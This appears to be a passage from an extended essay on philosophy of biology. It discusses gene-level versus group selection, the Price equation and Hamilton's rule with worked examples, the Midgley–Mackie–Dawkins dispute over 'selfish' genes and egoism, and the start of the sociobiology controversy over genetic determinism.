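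Dawkins had already partly accepted pluralism. At the start of *The Extended Phenotype*, he compared the two views of evolution to a Necker cube, a line drawing that we can see in either of two orientations. An essay in The New York Review of Books called this a "fatal concession". The concession is fatal to the claim that only the gene's-eye view is correct, but it leaves open whether that view is a correct one, even if not the only one.

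Lloyd (2005), in *Why the Gene Will Not Return*, rejects the pluralists' claim that they can give independent genic accounts of the causes in every selection process. She also rejects the claims that accepting genic accounts would dissolve the problem of the units of selection and that there are no targets of selection. Her point about independence has some force in the sickle-cell case, where we know to divide the environments of S into "beside A" and "beside S" only because we have found that the pair of alleles makes the difference.

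We can test these accounts by asking what each implies about an intervention. Suppose we could replace one copy of S with A in a fertilised egg. In an SS egg, the change would raise fitness from 0 to 1. In an AS egg, it would lower fitness from 1 to 0.85. We can work out both effects from the three genotype fitnesses, or from Sterelny and Kitcher's four allele fitnesses. At equilibrium, the average fitness of each allele is 0.87, and from these averages we can correctly infer that replacing copies of S at random would make no difference on average, but not that it would save some children and endanger others.

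Sober and Lewontin were therefore right about the averages. But their argument doesn't show that the four separate allele fitnesses are artifacts, because those fitnesses support the same conclusions about causes as the genotype fitnesses. Lloyd may be right that biologists found the four numbers by studying genotypes, but the numbers could still describe the causes correctly. Because they restate the genotype account, they can't show that it is wrong.

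### Translation between levels, and four questions

In 2002 the biologist Benjamin Kerr and the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith made the idea of equivalent descriptions more precise. They considered a population divided into groups, with two types of individual. We can describe selection in this population by listing the fitness of each type in each kind of group, or by listing the total output of each kind of group and each type's share of it. They showed that we can translate either list into the other without losing information.

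The mouse with a selfish genetic element is a simple illustration if we treat its two alleles as a group. A carrier passes on 1.6 copies of the gene, and 70 per cent of them are the driving allele. The driving allele therefore has a fitness of 1.12, and the other allele has the remaining 0.48. We can also calculate the original figures from these two fitnesses, since they add up to 1.6, and 1.12 divided by 1.6 is 70 per cent. Kerr and Godfrey-Smith recommended switching between the two descriptions because a pattern that is hard to see in one may be obvious in the other.

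This result applies only to complete lists. Averaging the fitness of S over all its partners throws information away, so the result doesn't apply there. It also doesn't settle what people mean by a "unit of selection". In Lloyd's terms, Gould was asking what interacts with the environment, while Dawkins was mainly asking what benefits in the long run.

Lloyd argues in *Units and Levels of Selection* that Dawkins also built causation into his notion of benefit. For him, a beneficiary both profits from selection and starts the causal chain leading to the trait, a role he gives to replicators. But she also quotes him as saying that the argument over groups and organisms is "a factual dispute about the level at which selection is most effective", whereas his own claim is about what biologists ought to mean by a unit of selection. A recommendation about meaning can be more or less useful, but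 it doesn't conflict with Gould's claim that foxes select hares.

Dawkins has continued to treat the two claims as rivals. In the Znews passage, he criticises Gould's view that selection acts at several levels, from genes through organisms and groups to species. He argues that genes aren't one of these levels, because they are replicators, while organisms, groups and species are vehicles. But a transposable element that multiplies within a genome succeeds through its own activity, so it belongs at the lowest level of selection as well as being a replicator.

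Samir Okasha's *Evolution and the Levels of Selection* (2006) distinguishes a process from a perspective. Genic selection is the process that occurs when genes within one body differ in their success, as selfish genetic elements and their rivals do. The gene's-eye view is a perspective we can take on almost any case of evolution by natural selection, including the evolution of fast hares. Much of the evidence for the process is excellent, but it doesn't show that the perspective reveals the causes of selection in every other case.

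Dawkins also applies his argument to species. American grey squirrels have driven red squirrels out of much of Britain, partly by spreading a virus that the greys resist. He denies that this is Darwinian selection, because no feature of a grey squirrel is a device for making red squirrels extinct. Its bushy tail evolved because squirrels with slightly different tails did worse than others of their own species. This is a good argument against species-level adaptations of that kind, but species could still differ in survival because of traits such as their variability. Lloyd and Gould argued in 1993 that this is a legitimate form of species selection, whether or not we call variability an adaptation.

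Dawkins came close to agreeing in a 1988 paper on what he called the evolution of evolvability. He suspected that the first segmented animal was a freak that did not do particularly well, but that its descendants could evolve in many directions and eventually branched into whole new groups. He prefers Williams's term "clade selection" for this and thinks calling it group selection would be confusing. A clade is an ancestor and all its descendants.

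### The quarrel over group selection

The zoologist V. C. Wynne-Edwards argued in 1962 that many animals hold back from breeding so that their population doesn't run out of food. Williams attacked this idea in 1966, and Dawkins followed him. In 1981 Dawkins wrote that biologists agreed that group selection could not work in nature except under very special conditions.

Dawkins acknowledged a possible exception, suggested by the philosopher J. L. Mackie's work. In this hypothetical case, some animals, called grudgers, help others but refuse to help any that have failed to return a favour, while cheats accept help and never return it. Cheats do best where nearly everyone cheats, but grudgers do best once they pass a certain frequency. Selection within each group would then push some groups towards all cheats and others towards all grudgers, and groups of grudgers might outlast groups of cheats.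 Dawkins said it was too early to know whether mathematical models would support this.

The American geneticist Sewall Wright complained in 1980 that Williams, Dawkins and John Maynard Smith had refuted only one kind of group selection, Wynne-Edwards's, in which groups have adaptations of their own, such as restraint in breeding. Wright's theory required only that some local populations do better than others and so affect which genes spread through the species. *Units and Levels of Selection* explains that the groups in his theory interacted with the environment but didn't need group-level adaptations.

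Early mathematical models also made group selection look weaker than it might be. They usually assumed that migrants from every group mixed in a common pool and formed new groups at random. This tends to make the new groups alike unless they are very small, and selection between groups requires differences between them. In 1978 the biologist Michael Wade criticised this assumption. If the founders of each new group all come from a single old group, the groups stay more different, and selection between them can work under a much wider range of conditions.

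### The Price equation with groups

The Price equation, which calculated the spread of an allele among four birds, can also separate selection between groups from selection within them. For groups of equal size, it becomes:

Δp = Cov(W, P) / w̄ + E(W × ΔP) / w̄

Here P is the share of altruists in a group, W is the average number of young its members raise, and ΔP is the change in that share from parents to young. E means the average over groups, and w̄ is the average number of young per animal in the whole population. The first term measures how far groups with more altruists raise more young, and the second measures how the share of altruists changes within groups.

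Imagine two groups of ten animals whose offspring inherit their parent's type. Each animal would raise two offspring by itself. An altruist gives up one of its own offspring but enables every animal in its group, including itself, to raise half an offspring more on average.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Whole population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altruists among the parents | 8 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 10 of 20 |
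| Young per altruist | 5 | 2 | 4.4 |
| Young per selfish animal | 6 | 3 | 3.6 |
| Altruists among the young | 40 of 52 | 4 of 28 | 44 of 80 |

Selfish animals do better in both groups, so the share of altruists falls from 80 to 77 per cent in the first and from 20 to 14 per cent in the second. But their share of the whole population rises from 50 to 55 per cent, because the first group raises nearly twice as many young as the second. In the Price equation, the terms for selection between and within groups are 0.36 / 4 = 0.09 and −0.16 / 4 = −0.04, which add up to the increase of 0.05.

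Hamilton used Price's method in 1975 to connect group selection with his own rule. In this example, the cost of altruism, c, is 1, and the benefit, b, is 0.5 × 10 = 5. The coefficient r measures how much more often an altruist's help goes to altruists than a selfish animal's help would. Counting the animal itself, an altruist's group is on average 68 per cent altruists, and a selfish animal's group is 32 per cent altruists. The difference gives r = 0.36, so rb = 1.8, which is greater than c, and altruism spreads.

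Hamilton's rule also gives the size of the change. The net gain, rb − c, is 0.8. If we multiply it by the variance in altruism among the animals, 0.25, and divide by w̄, which is 4, we again get 0.05. Many biologists conclude from results like this that kin selection and group selection are the same process described in two ways.

The result also explains why altruism depends on how groups form. If the animals joined groups of ten at random, r would be only 0.1 on average, because the altruist is itself one of the ten and its nine companions would be no more altruistic than anyone else's. Then rb would be 0.5, less than the cost of 1, and altruism would decline.

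Maynard Smith had long insisted that kin selection and group selection were different. In 1987 he wrote that he had been "for a long time bewildered" when the biologist David Sloan Wilson described one of his models as group selection. The model's interesting results appeared only when group members were related, which Maynard Smith had for years called kin selection. He now attributed much of the disagreement to terminology and accepted some responsibility for it.

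Dawkins had relied on the same classification in 1981. He accepted that the theoretical objections to group selection would largely vanish if a group's members were genetically more alike than members of the population at large. Families meet this condition, but he said that selection among families is kin selection, "not group selection at all". If the two descriptions are equivalent, calling it kin selection gives us no reason to think differences between groups are unimportant.

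### When the arithmetic misleads

The Price equation can attribute change to selection between groups even when the groups have no effect. Suppose that two fields hold ten hares each. Eight of the hares in one field and two in the other have allele F. Hares with F raise three young and the rest raise two, wherever they live. For simplicity, each hare again has one parent. The frequency of F rises from 0.5 to 0.6. The equation attributes 0.036 of this 0.1 increase, more than a third, to selection between fields, because the hares in the first field raise more young in total. But the field a hare lives in does not affect how many young it raises.

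One solution is contextual analysis, a statistical method that the biologists Lorraine Heisler and John Damuth introduced to this debate in 1987. It compares similar animals in different groups. A hare with F raises three young in either field, so the method correctly shows no effect of the field. An altruist raises five young in one group and two in the other, so the method shows a large effect of the group.

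Contextual analysis also has a problem, because it can report a group effect on fitness even when every group produces the same number of young. If each field has just enough food for 25 young hares, a fast hare will raise fewer young where it has many fast rivals than where it has few. The method will count this as an effect of the group on the hares' fitness, yet it would be strange to say that one field is outcompeting the other when both always produce 25 young.

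Another difficulty is that the value of help can depend on how many others are helping. Biologists can still keep Hamilton's rule by defining b and c as statistical averages, but these averages can change as altruism spreads, much as the fitness of S changes with its frequency. In 2013 Benjamin Allen, Martin Nowak and E. O. Wilson argued that this version of the rule can only describe a change that has already been measured, not predict or explain it. The criticism is fair when biologists have only the averages, but much weaker when they know separately how each additional helper affects survival.

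Okasha argued in a 2016 paper on kin and multilevel selection that two descriptions can give the same changes in gene frequency without representing the causes equally well. A honeybee colony, for example, survives the winter or dies largely as a whole. A worker that collects more nectar affects her relatives' reproduction by helping the colony survive, and a description in terms of colonies explicitly includes this step. When a bird warns a few relatives in a large, loose flock, there may be no step in which the flock succeeds or fails as a whole.

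Descriptions that predict the same gene frequencies can therefore still leave causal questions open. Biologists can investigate these questions with experiments, such as moving hares between fields or adding workers to a colony. But if two descriptions agree about the results of all such experiments, as the genotype account and the four allele fitnesses do for sickle cells, it is hard to see what further causal fact could make only one of them right.

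### Whether Dawkins's argument against group selection was misguided

Tanghe calls Dawkins's case against group selection misguided and regards *The Selfish Gene* as a scientific milestone that also became a millstone. In Tanghe's view, this happened because Dawkins's original theory remained influential, whereas scientific theories usually develop beyond their first popular statement.

The word "misguided" is fair if it refers to the argument from copying. Groups don't make exact copies of themselves, but neither do hares, so if inexact copying ruled out selection among groups, it would also rule out selection among hares. Dawkins used a similar argument much later against E. O. Wilson, the Harvard biologist who had come to support group selection. Chemistry World's *Why Richard Dawkins’ The selfish gene is only part of the story* quotes Dawkins's objection that the gene is "on its own as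 a 'replicator'". Wilson could accept that and still hold that competition between groups affects which genes get copied.

Dawkins had a better argument, inherited from Williams and Hamilton, that selfish individuals gain at the expense of altruists in the same group. This effect is the −0.04 in the Price equation, and selection between groups has to overcome it. The argument still counts against the claim that animals generally act for the good of the species, but it doesn't show that selection between groups is always too weak. The strength of that selection depends on how much the groups differ and how strongly those differences affect their success.

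An experiment with hens, begun by the animal breeder William Muir in 1982, showed how strong selection between groups can be. Hens crowded into cages often peck one another, sometimes to death, and a hen that lays well may do so partly by bullying the others. Muir housed hens with the same father together and chose which hens to breed from by the performance of the whole cage. Within a few generations, yearly mortality fell from 68 per cent to about 9 per cent, and egg production per hen more than doubled.

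Kin selection also explains the result, since the hens in each cage were sisters or half-sisters. But we know what caused some alleles to spread, because Muir kept or rejected whole families according to how their cages performed. A peaceful hen with violent sisters was unlikely to leave any chicks, even if she could have laid many eggs in a cage of her own. In wild populations no breeder makes this choice, so biologists must find out how often groups succeed or fail as units.

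## Midgley, Mackie and Dawkins on selfish genes and selfish people

Between 1978 and 1983, Dawkins and the philosophers J. L. Mackie and Mary Midgley argued in the journal *Philosophy* about whether *The Selfish Gene* had confused the selfishness of genes with the selfishness of people. In everyday English, "selfish" mainly describes motives, so it is harder than "peaceful" to use for behaviour alone. William Muir's hens became more peaceful because he bred from the most productive cages. We can call the later hens peaceful even though his records don't tell us whether they felt friendlier or were just harder to provoke.

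In *The Law of the Jungle* (1978), Mackie praised Dawkins's book and asked what it implied for morality. Midgley replied a year later in *Gene-juggling* that Dawkins was an "uncritical philosophic egoist" who knew little about genetics or animals. Egoism here is the theory that people ultimately want only their own good. Both men answered in 1981, Mackie in *Genes and Egoism* and Dawkins in a paper nearly as angry as hers. In *Selfish Genes and Social Darwinism* (1983), Midgley apologised for losing her temper but kept her main objections.

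### Suckers, cheats and grudgers

Mackie took the phrase "the law of the jungle" in his title from Rudyard Kipling, who used it for a code that required wolves to support their pack. Most people now use it to mean ruthless competition. Mackie thought neither idea described how nature works, and he used a model from *The Selfish Gene* to explain why.

In the model, birds pick up dangerous ticks. A bird can remove most of them but can't reach the top of its own head, so it needs another bird's help. Suckers groom any bird that needs it, while cheats accept grooming and never return it. If these are the only two types, cheats always do better, because they get the same grooming but spend no time grooming others. Suckers therefore disappear, even if the ticks then kill off the cheats.

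Dawkins added a third type, the grudger, which grooms strangers and birds that have groomed it, but never again grooms a bird that has failed to return the favour. Whether grudgers do well depends on how many there are. Suppose that every pair of birds meets three times and that each bird can groom the other at each meeting. A grooming adds 3 units to the fitness of the bird that receives it and costs the groomer 1. Two grudgers each gain 2 per meeting, or 6 in total. A grudger that meets a cheat loses 1 the first time and then stops, while the cheat gains 3. Two cheats gain nothing from each other. If p is the share of grudgers in a population of grudgers and cheats, the average scores are:

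grudger: 6p − (1 − p) = 7p − 1

cheat: 3p

| Share of grudgers | Grudger's score | Cheat's score | Next generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.3 | 0.3 | fewer grudgers |
| 25% | 0.75 | 0.75 | no change |
| 50% | 2.5 | 1.5 | more grudgers |

The model is bistable, meaning that the population reaches one of two stable outcomes depending on where it starts. With these numbers, grudgers take over if they start above 25 per cent and die out if they start below it. More meetings lower the threshold, to about 6 per cent if each pair meets ten times. If each pair meets only once, grudgers can never win, because they treat every bird as a sucker would.

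Midgley missed this when she reported Dawkins as concluding that grudgers "might well do best of all". As Dawkins pointed out, neither type is better in itself, and whichever passes the critical frequency does better from then on. Mackie's argument for group selection also relied on this dependence on frequency. Dawkins commented on a draft of Mackie's paper and agreed that selection could work this way if something kept the populations apart. He suggested that sex might be an example. A clone of females that reproduced without males would multiply faster at first, but might later die out because it could not adapt to new conditions.

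Mackie also noticed that suckers can endanger grudgers. When there are no cheats, the two types behave identically, so suckers may become common by chance. In the example above, once more than half the birds are suckers, a rare cheat does better than the others because it gains 9 from each sucker it meets.

Mackie then compared the birds with people, writing that a grudger is "rather like you and me" and that suckers resemble saints, who return good for evil. This seemed to him to support Nietzsche's view that Christian morality does harm, though he added that the danger was probably small in practice because so few people behave like saints. He also warned that we can't simply apply conclusions from biological models to human beings.

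Midgley treated Mackie's argument as a case for egoism. This was unfair, because he had said at the start that the question of conscious motives "does not arise", and in 1983 she accepted that his conclusions were modest. Her more interesting criticism was that the grudger model does not fit animal life. She argued that social birds and mammals groom friends and relatives rather than all comers, and rarely hold lasting grudges. She cited Jane Goodall's account of a chimpanzee called Flo. After a male named Mike attacked her, Flo followed him, screaming and with her hand bleeding, until he patted and kissed her. Midgley also argued that a man who followed the grudger's rule would usually regard his employer as his best friend and his children as enemies.

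Dawkins replied that all models simplify. Physicists imagine trains travelling at nearly the speed of light, and it would be pedantic to object that trains can't go that fast. The model also doesn't require animals to calculate benefits, as biologists do, or even to remember favours. Cleaner fish eat parasites from the mouths of larger fish, which usually let them swim away. Because the cleaners stay in one place and their clients come back to it, a large fish that spares its cleaner can use it again.

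This is a good answer to the complaint about calculation. But the chimpanzees are a problem for the model's account of behaviour as well as feelings, because animals that make up after a fight are not following the grudger's rule. A bird that never forgives can lose a useful partner over a single mistake, and later theory gave Midgley some support. In 1992 Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund simulated populations in which individuals sometimes made mistakes, and strict reciprocators eventually gave way to more generous types that forgave some failures to cooperate.

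### What "selfish" means

Midgley began her paper by stating that genes can't be selfish "any more than atoms can be jealous". She took Dawkins's central claim to be that people's emotions are entirely self-interested, and thought he had based it on speculation about the emotions of genes.

Dawkins had made no such claim about genes. His technical definitions of selfishness and altruism leave out motives. He explained that, by these definitions, an oak tree would be altruistic if it grew fewer leaves than was best for it and so let more light reach the saplings around it. He asked why Midgley had not also complained that physicists attribute "charm" to particles. In *Misunderstanding Richard Dawkins*, Stangroom concludes that Midgley confused levels of analysis, since selfish genes can produce altruistic animals, and he is right about her opening pages.

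In 1983 Midgley made a much stronger case by asking instead whether "selfish" was a good technical term. She argued that a technical definition usually narrows a word's ordinary meaning, but this one removes the motive, which is the main thing the ordinary word describes. Nobody confuses a particle's "charm" with personal charm, but many sentences about selfish genes also make sense as familiar remarks about selfish people. "Self-replicating" or "competitive" would have avoided this. She also noted that Dawkins defines the term on page 4 of the book, after writing of "ruthless selfishness" on page 2.

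Dawkins had come close to conceding the point. He wrote that if he described an elephant as selfish, he would have to state "over and over again" which sense he meant, because elephants may have selfish feelings. He thought genes did not require this caution because they obviously have no feelings. But the opening pages of *The Selfish Gene* are also about people, who have selfish feelings more certainly than elephants do.

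The journalist Andrew Brown once judged that Midgley had misunderstood Dawkins, but he makes a criticism related to hers in *Not selfish — and not really genes* (Brown, 2026), an essay for the fiftieth anniversary of *The Selfish Gene*. He finds two technical senses of "selfish" in the book. In the first, a gene is selfish if it spreads by making its carriers behave altruistically, as when worker bees die defending a queen who will lay more eggs with the same gene. In the second, a gene is selfish if it is distinct enough for selection to act on it. Brown thinks Dawkins could have prevented a lot of confusion by inventing a new word for the second sense.

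Brown's distinction helps explain a sentence that Midgley found absurd, in which Dawkins calls the gene the fundamental unit of selection "and therefore of self-interest". The "therefore" is justified only if having self-interest means no more than being something that selection can preserve. Midgley answered that only a self can have self-interest, and "there are no selves in the DNA". By 1981 Dawkins was also using a neutral word, "optimon", for whatever benefits from an adaptation.

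### Robot vehicles

Midgley thought a scientist could turn a metaphor into a useful model by deciding which parts of the comparison to drop. Biologists who talk about mechanisms in the body, for example, have agreed to drop the implication that somebody invented them. In "selfish gene", the part to drop is the conscious motive. Midgley accused Dawkins of disowning the motive when challenged and then relying on it again, because without it he could say nothing about human psychology.

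Midgley's main example was a sentence from Dawkins's preface, which describes people as survival machines, "robot vehicles blindly programmed to preserve the selfish molecules known as genes". She expected him to defend it as a metaphor, but he called it "the literal truth", provided that readers defined certain key words as biologists do. Midgley replied that he had defined only "gene" and "selfish", when the words that needed attention were "machine", "vehicle" and "blindly programmed". She argued that only a conscious agent can literally program something, and that genes are parts of the bodies they supposedly drive, whereas people can get out of their cars.

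Midgley has the stronger argument. Dawkins compares animals to computers that people have programmed to win at chess. A chess computer is programmed to win in two senses. The programmer chose its code because it wins games, and the computer itself searches for winning positions. Only something like the first is true of a gull, since selection preserved its alleles because of their effects, but nothing in the gull searches for ways to preserve alleles. The preface is therefore defensible if "programmed to preserve" refers only to how the gull's behaviour evolved, but false if it describes a goal the gull pursues.

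Even a sympathetic reader could take the sentence in a stronger sense. At the end of his reply, Dawkins quotes the computer scientist Christopher Evans, who found the theory "virtually irrefutable" and described it as the "total prostitution of all animal life" to the "blind purposiveness" of genes. Evans read a theory about what lasts as a theory about whose purposes animals serve. Whether "programmed" also implies that people can't act otherwise is a separate question, part of the dispute over genetic determinism.

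Brown regards the division between replicators and vehicles as the book's most important mistake. Like David Hull, he argues that one molecule can be both, as early RNA probably was. He also complains that Dawkins "denied all agency" to organisms. That fairly describes the robots in the preface, but not Dawkins's 2024 position that organisms really are agents.

### "Born selfish"

Midgley also objected to a passage in which Dawkins compares our genes to successful Chicago gangsters. She wrote that telling people they are essentially gangsters was "monstrously irresponsible", but she had misread the passage. Dawkins answered that he was talking about genes, and that his point was only that we can guess something about a man from the kind of world he has prospered in. He could equally have chosen a man who had risen to the top of the Church of England.

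Midgley had a stronger case against a sentence on the next page of *The Selfish Gene*, which is explicitly about people: "Let us try to teach generosity and altruism, because we are born selfish." If "selfish" has its technical sense here, the sentence means that people naturally tend to improve their own chances of survival at others' expense. But much of the book explains why animals often reduce their own chances to help their relatives. If the word has its ordinary sense, the sentence is about motives, which Dawkins said were not his subject. The claim that we are born selfish would follow from his theory only if "we" meant our genes, which cannot be taught generosity.

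Mackie linked the two levels more carefully, arguing that selection for genes has a strong tendency to produce individually selfish behaviour because an animal's genes are more certainly in its own body than in anyone else's. This fits Hamilton's rule and gives us a reason to expect animals to favour themselves when the benefits are equal. But the argument applies to oak trees as much as to people, so it can't show that someone who shares food secretly wants something in return.

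Dawkins wrote in 1981 that, from what he knew of human psychology, he doubted that our emotional nature was fundamentally selfish. In his 2006 introduction to the book's thirtieth-anniversary edition, he went further, calling "born selfish" misleading and asking readers to mentally delete that "rogue sentence" and others like it. Midgley had italicized the same words in 1979, and on this point her objection succeeded.

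A similar problem arises near the end of the book, where Dawkins suggests that people might deliberately cultivate pure, disinterested altruism, which he says "has no place in nature". Midgley pointed out that the book describes altruism in nature throughout, so Dawkins can't mean altruism in his technical sense here. He presumably means an unselfish motive, but the theory of gene selection gives no reason to think that evolution couldn't have produced one. ProSocial World's *Why Is Everyone Still So Muddled About Selfish Genes* contrasts the "born selfish" position with that of the primatologists Frans de Waal and Sarah Blaffer Hrdy, who consider generosity just as natural as selfishness.

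### Cooperating genes

Midgley thought that Dawkins's psychology depended on bad genetics. Genes work together, she argued, and the effect of one often depends on many others. She believed his theory required each piece of behaviour to have its own gene, and each gene to compete with all the rest. She also complained that he supported this with a single example that biologists had overused, the geneticist Walter Rothenbuhler's study of honeybees.

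Hygienic bees open the wax-covered cells of diseased larvae and throw the larvae out, while other bees leave them. Rothenbuhler crossed a hygienic strain with a non-hygienic one, then crossed the hybrids back to the hygienic strain. Of the 29 resulting colonies, six opened cells and removed larvae, nine opened cells but left the larvae inside, and 14 did not open cells. When he opened the cells himself, six of those 14 removed the larvae. The colonies therefore fell into four groups of similar size, as we would expect if one gene affected opening and another affected removal.

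Midgley said that it would take about seventy generations of breeding to rule out the possibility that each "gene" was a cluster of neighbouring genes. She was right to be cautious, because in 2002 Keryn Lapidge and her colleagues found signs that at least seven regions of the bee's genome affect this behaviour. But Dawkins's argument didn't depend on there being exactly two genes. His definition of a gene could include a cluster that stays together for long enough, and a gene "for" a behaviour only has to account for a difference in it.

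Midgley had considered the correct reading of Dawkins's theory, that a gene competes only with its own alleles. She wrote in a comment in brackets that he couldn't really mean this, because it would allow genes to cooperate everywhere else and "destroy his case entirely". But his case was that genes do compete in this way, and that alleles often beat their rivals by working well with other genes. Her mistake is understandable if she thought he was trying to derive selfish people from universal conflict among genes, but his account of evolution doesn't require such conflict.

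The dispute over "one gene, one strategy" models is less one-sided. Dawkins defended them as a simplification that most of his colleagues used, including John Maynard Smith, whom Midgley had praised. He suspected that adding realistic genetics would change the models' exact predictions but not their main principles. In the grudger model, for example, the threshold might move if dozens of genes affected how readily a bird grooms, but there could still be one.

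### Fitness as an aim

Midgley's last major objection to the theory was that "maximum genetic fitness" isn't an aim. In her view, having as many surviving relatives as possible "simply is 'being selected'", so it can't also be what selection is for. She compared it with the economist's imaginary man who only maximises profits. We can't predict what he will do until we know when he will count his profits, because a plan that maximises them over six months may be ruinous over a lifetime. An animal's success likewise depends on when we count its surviving relatives, since webbed feet may become useful to its descendants long after it dies.

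In his reply to Midgley, Dawkins said little more than that fitness was a difficult technical concept and that she had misunderstood it. The philosophers Susan Mills and John Beatty gave a better answer to the charge of circularity in 1979. They argued that fitness is an organism's propensity to leave offspring, rather than the number it actually leaves. If lightning kills one of two identical hares, the survivor was lucky but no fitter than the other. A flood that makes webbed feet useful years later doesn't change how fit an animal was in the conditions it lived in.

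Her question about when to count is harder to dismiss. Suppose a population has three females for every male, and each female raises two young. Each male then fathers six on average. A mother of four daughters and a mother of four sons have the same number of children, but the first can expect 8 grandchildren and the second 24. A biologist who stopped counting at children would miss the selection in favour of sons. Biologists can choose the right period once they know how a trait works, so this doesn't make fitness useless. But it supports Midgley's view that fitness is a way of keeping score, and that the animal need not be trying to raise the score. She wrote that an individual that is to leave descendants faces "a great many disasters which he has to avoid" instead of one goal.

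### What parents want

Midgley argued that kin selection refutes egoism, because animals that sought only their own safety would have died out once their young began to need long and demanding care. This is a good argument that selection can favour care that burdens parents, but it doesn't show that parents want their children's good for its own sake. A mother might comfort a crying baby only because the crying distresses her.

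Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson examined this problem in *Unto Others* (1998). They distinguished evolutionary altruism, behaviour that raises another's fitness at the expense of one's own, from psychological altruism, a desire for another's good for its own sake. Dawkins's oak could be an evolutionary altruist without having a mind. A man who buys a present purely to please a friend is a psychological altruist, even if the present has no effect on how many children he has. Parental care is not evolutionary altruism if we measure fitness by number of offspring, because raising young is how parents reproduce.

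Midgley had tried to settle the psychological question with an argument from Joseph Butler, an eighteenth-century bishop. Butler said that a desire isn't selfish merely because it is our own and we enjoy satisfying it. Helping a friend pleases us because we already wanted the friend to be well. Sober and Wilson replied that egoism could still be true even if Butler is right about this, because we may have wanted the friend to be well in the first place because we expected it to make us feel better.

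They therefore asked which kind of motive natural selection would be more likely to produce. Imagine two parents, an altruist and a hedonist, who both notice when their child is in danger. The altruist wants the child to be safe, and so helps. The hedonist wants only pleasure and freedom from pain. For the hedonist to help, the child's danger must cause distress, the distress must outweigh other discomforts, and helping must seem the best way to end it. If each step works 95 per cent of the time, the hedonist helps in about 86 per cent of cases. If the altruist's single step is equally dependable, the altruist helps in 95 per cent.

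Sober and Wilson thought that a parent with both motives would be more reliable still. If each motive fails independently one time in ten, both will fail only one time in a hundred. They also argued that an altruistic desire would have been easy to evolve and would have taken few resources to maintain, because even a hedonist needs to form beliefs about how the child is doing. They concluded that selection probably gave people some altruistic ultimate desires alongside selfish ones.

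This argument's weak point is its assumption that the hedonist's extra steps are fragile. In a 2007 paper, the philosopher Stephen Stich suggested that selection could have built the link between helping and relief so firmly into the mind that no other belief could disturb it. A hedonist of this kind might be just as reliable as an altruist. The altruist's desire also has to compete with hunger, fear and tiredness, so one step may not be enough to produce help. Selection can only act on variants that arise. If animals already avoided pain before they cared for their young, making a child's cry painful may have been an easier change than creating a new kind of desire.

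Experiments on people address the question more directly. In 1981 Daniel Batson and his colleagues had 44 women watch what they believed was a live broadcast of a student, Elaine, receiving painful electric shocks. Each woman could offer to take Elaine's place. The researchers told half of them that Elaine shared their values and interests, which they expected to increase empathy. They also told half that if they didn't help, they could leave after two of the ten rounds, and the other half that they would have to watch all ten.

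| | Free to leave early | Had to keep watching |
|---|---|---|
| Elaine described as different | 2 of 11 helped | 7 of 11 helped |
| Elaine described as similar | 10 of 11 helped | 9 of 11 helped |

Most of the women who thought Elaine was different left if they could, as we would expect if they wanted to end their own distress. Most of those who thought she was similar helped even when they could have left. The groups are small, but the difference between 2 and 10 helpers out of 11 is large, and it counts against the idea that the second group wanted only to stop watching.

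An egoist can reply that the helpers expected the memory to trouble them after they left. Eric Stocks and his colleagues tested this in 2009 by telling some participants that a training exercise would make them forget a person's appeal for help. Participants whom the researchers had encouraged to feel empathy were more willing to help than the others, even when they expected to forget the appeal. The egoist could still say that these participants wanted the satisfaction of deciding to help, which they would feel before the memory disappeared.

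## The charge of genetic determinism in the sociobiology controversy

Besides objecting to the word "selfish", critics accused Dawkins of genetic determinism, roughly the view that genes settle what people are like and what they do. They had made the same charge a year earlier against the ant specialist E. O. Wilson, whose *Sociobiology* (1975) was a huge survey of the biological basis of social behaviour. Only the first and last of its 27 chapters concentrated on people, but they provoked most of the controversy.

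### Wilson and his critics

Wilson had expected some criticism. Daly (1975) reported in *The Second Wave Hits Wilson* that Wilson also foresaw a first wave of praise from scientists who shared his assumptions. The second wave, of criticism, came that November, with an hour of mostly hostile questions at a crowded talk and a letter in The New York Review of Books. Sixteen scientists, teachers, doctors and students from the Boston area signed the letter, including Wilson's Harvard colleagues Richard Lewontin and Stephen Jay Gould.

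In *Against "Sociobiology"*, Allen, Beckwith and colleagues (1975) described E. O. Wilson's *Sociobiology* as the latest in a long line of theories that presented the privileges of a class, race or sex as natural. They wrote that earlier theories of this kind had helped to justify sterilisation laws in the United States and the eugenics policies that led to the gas chambers in Nazi Germany.

Wilson's critics also had scientific objections. He had written about genes for conformity and spite, but they knew of no evidence for such genes. They thought using words like "slavery" and "caste" for insects made the human institutions look natural. They pointed out that human societies can change within a few generations, which is too fast for natural selection. Wilson had suggested that a "multiplier effect" could turn small genetic changes into large social ones, but they complained that he gave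 no grounds for believing this.

In *For Sociobiology*, Wilson (1975) called the letter "an openly partisan attack". The New York Review of Books printed the full reply in December, and in it he rejected the association with Nazi Germany as "ugly, irresponsible, and totally false". He had already written that ant slavery probably held no lesson for human beings. Two of the signatories worked in his building, yet he heard about the letter only three days before it appeared.

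One of Wilson's complaints was about a quotation. The critics had quoted the geneticist Theodosius Dobzhansky's view that culture had taken over from genes in human evolution, followed by Wilson's comment that "the very opposite could be true". Wilson answered that the two remarks were fourteen lines apart in his book, and that his comment made a separate point, that a trait's absence from a few societies doesn't prove it has no genetic basis. The complaint seems justified, since he also wrote on that page that genes had "given away most of their sovereignty" to culture. But he added that they kept some influence over differences between cultures, and his critics had good reason to ask for evidence of that.

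In early 1978, protesters from the International Committee Against Racism took over the stage at a scientific meeting in Washington and poured water on Wilson's head. Gould, who was on the same panel, condemned them.

Lewontin, the neurobiologist Steven Rose and the psychologist Leon Kamin extended the attack to Dawkins in *Not in Our Genes* (1984). Dawkins had written in *The Selfish Gene* that genes "created us, body and mind", but *Not in Our Genes* quoted him as saying that they "control us, body and mind". Steven Pinker later complained about the change in *The Blank Slate* (2002). It matters because genes could help to create a brain that then learns, deliberates and revises its decisions. Still, Dawkins's own sentence presents genes as the sole creators of people, which anyone who accepts the parity thesis would dispute. It also comes just after he has described organisms as "lumbering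 robots". In notes to the 1989 edition, he explained that a robot need not be rigid or stupid.

*Not in Our Genes* also makes an argument that doesn't depend on the misquotation. Wilson and Dawkins both said that people could resist their genes. Lewontin, Rose and Kamin asked what could do the resisting if biology explained behaviour, and accused Wilson and Dawkins of bringing in free will from outside, like Descartes's immaterial soul. Dawkins replied in 1989 that genes have only a statistical influence on behaviour, which other influences can modify or override. This doesn't require a soul, since someone afraid of heights who learns to climb is using one part of the brain to manage another, and both parts developed with the help of genes.

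### Four claims called determinism

The two sides often misunderstood each other because they used "determinism" for at least four claims.

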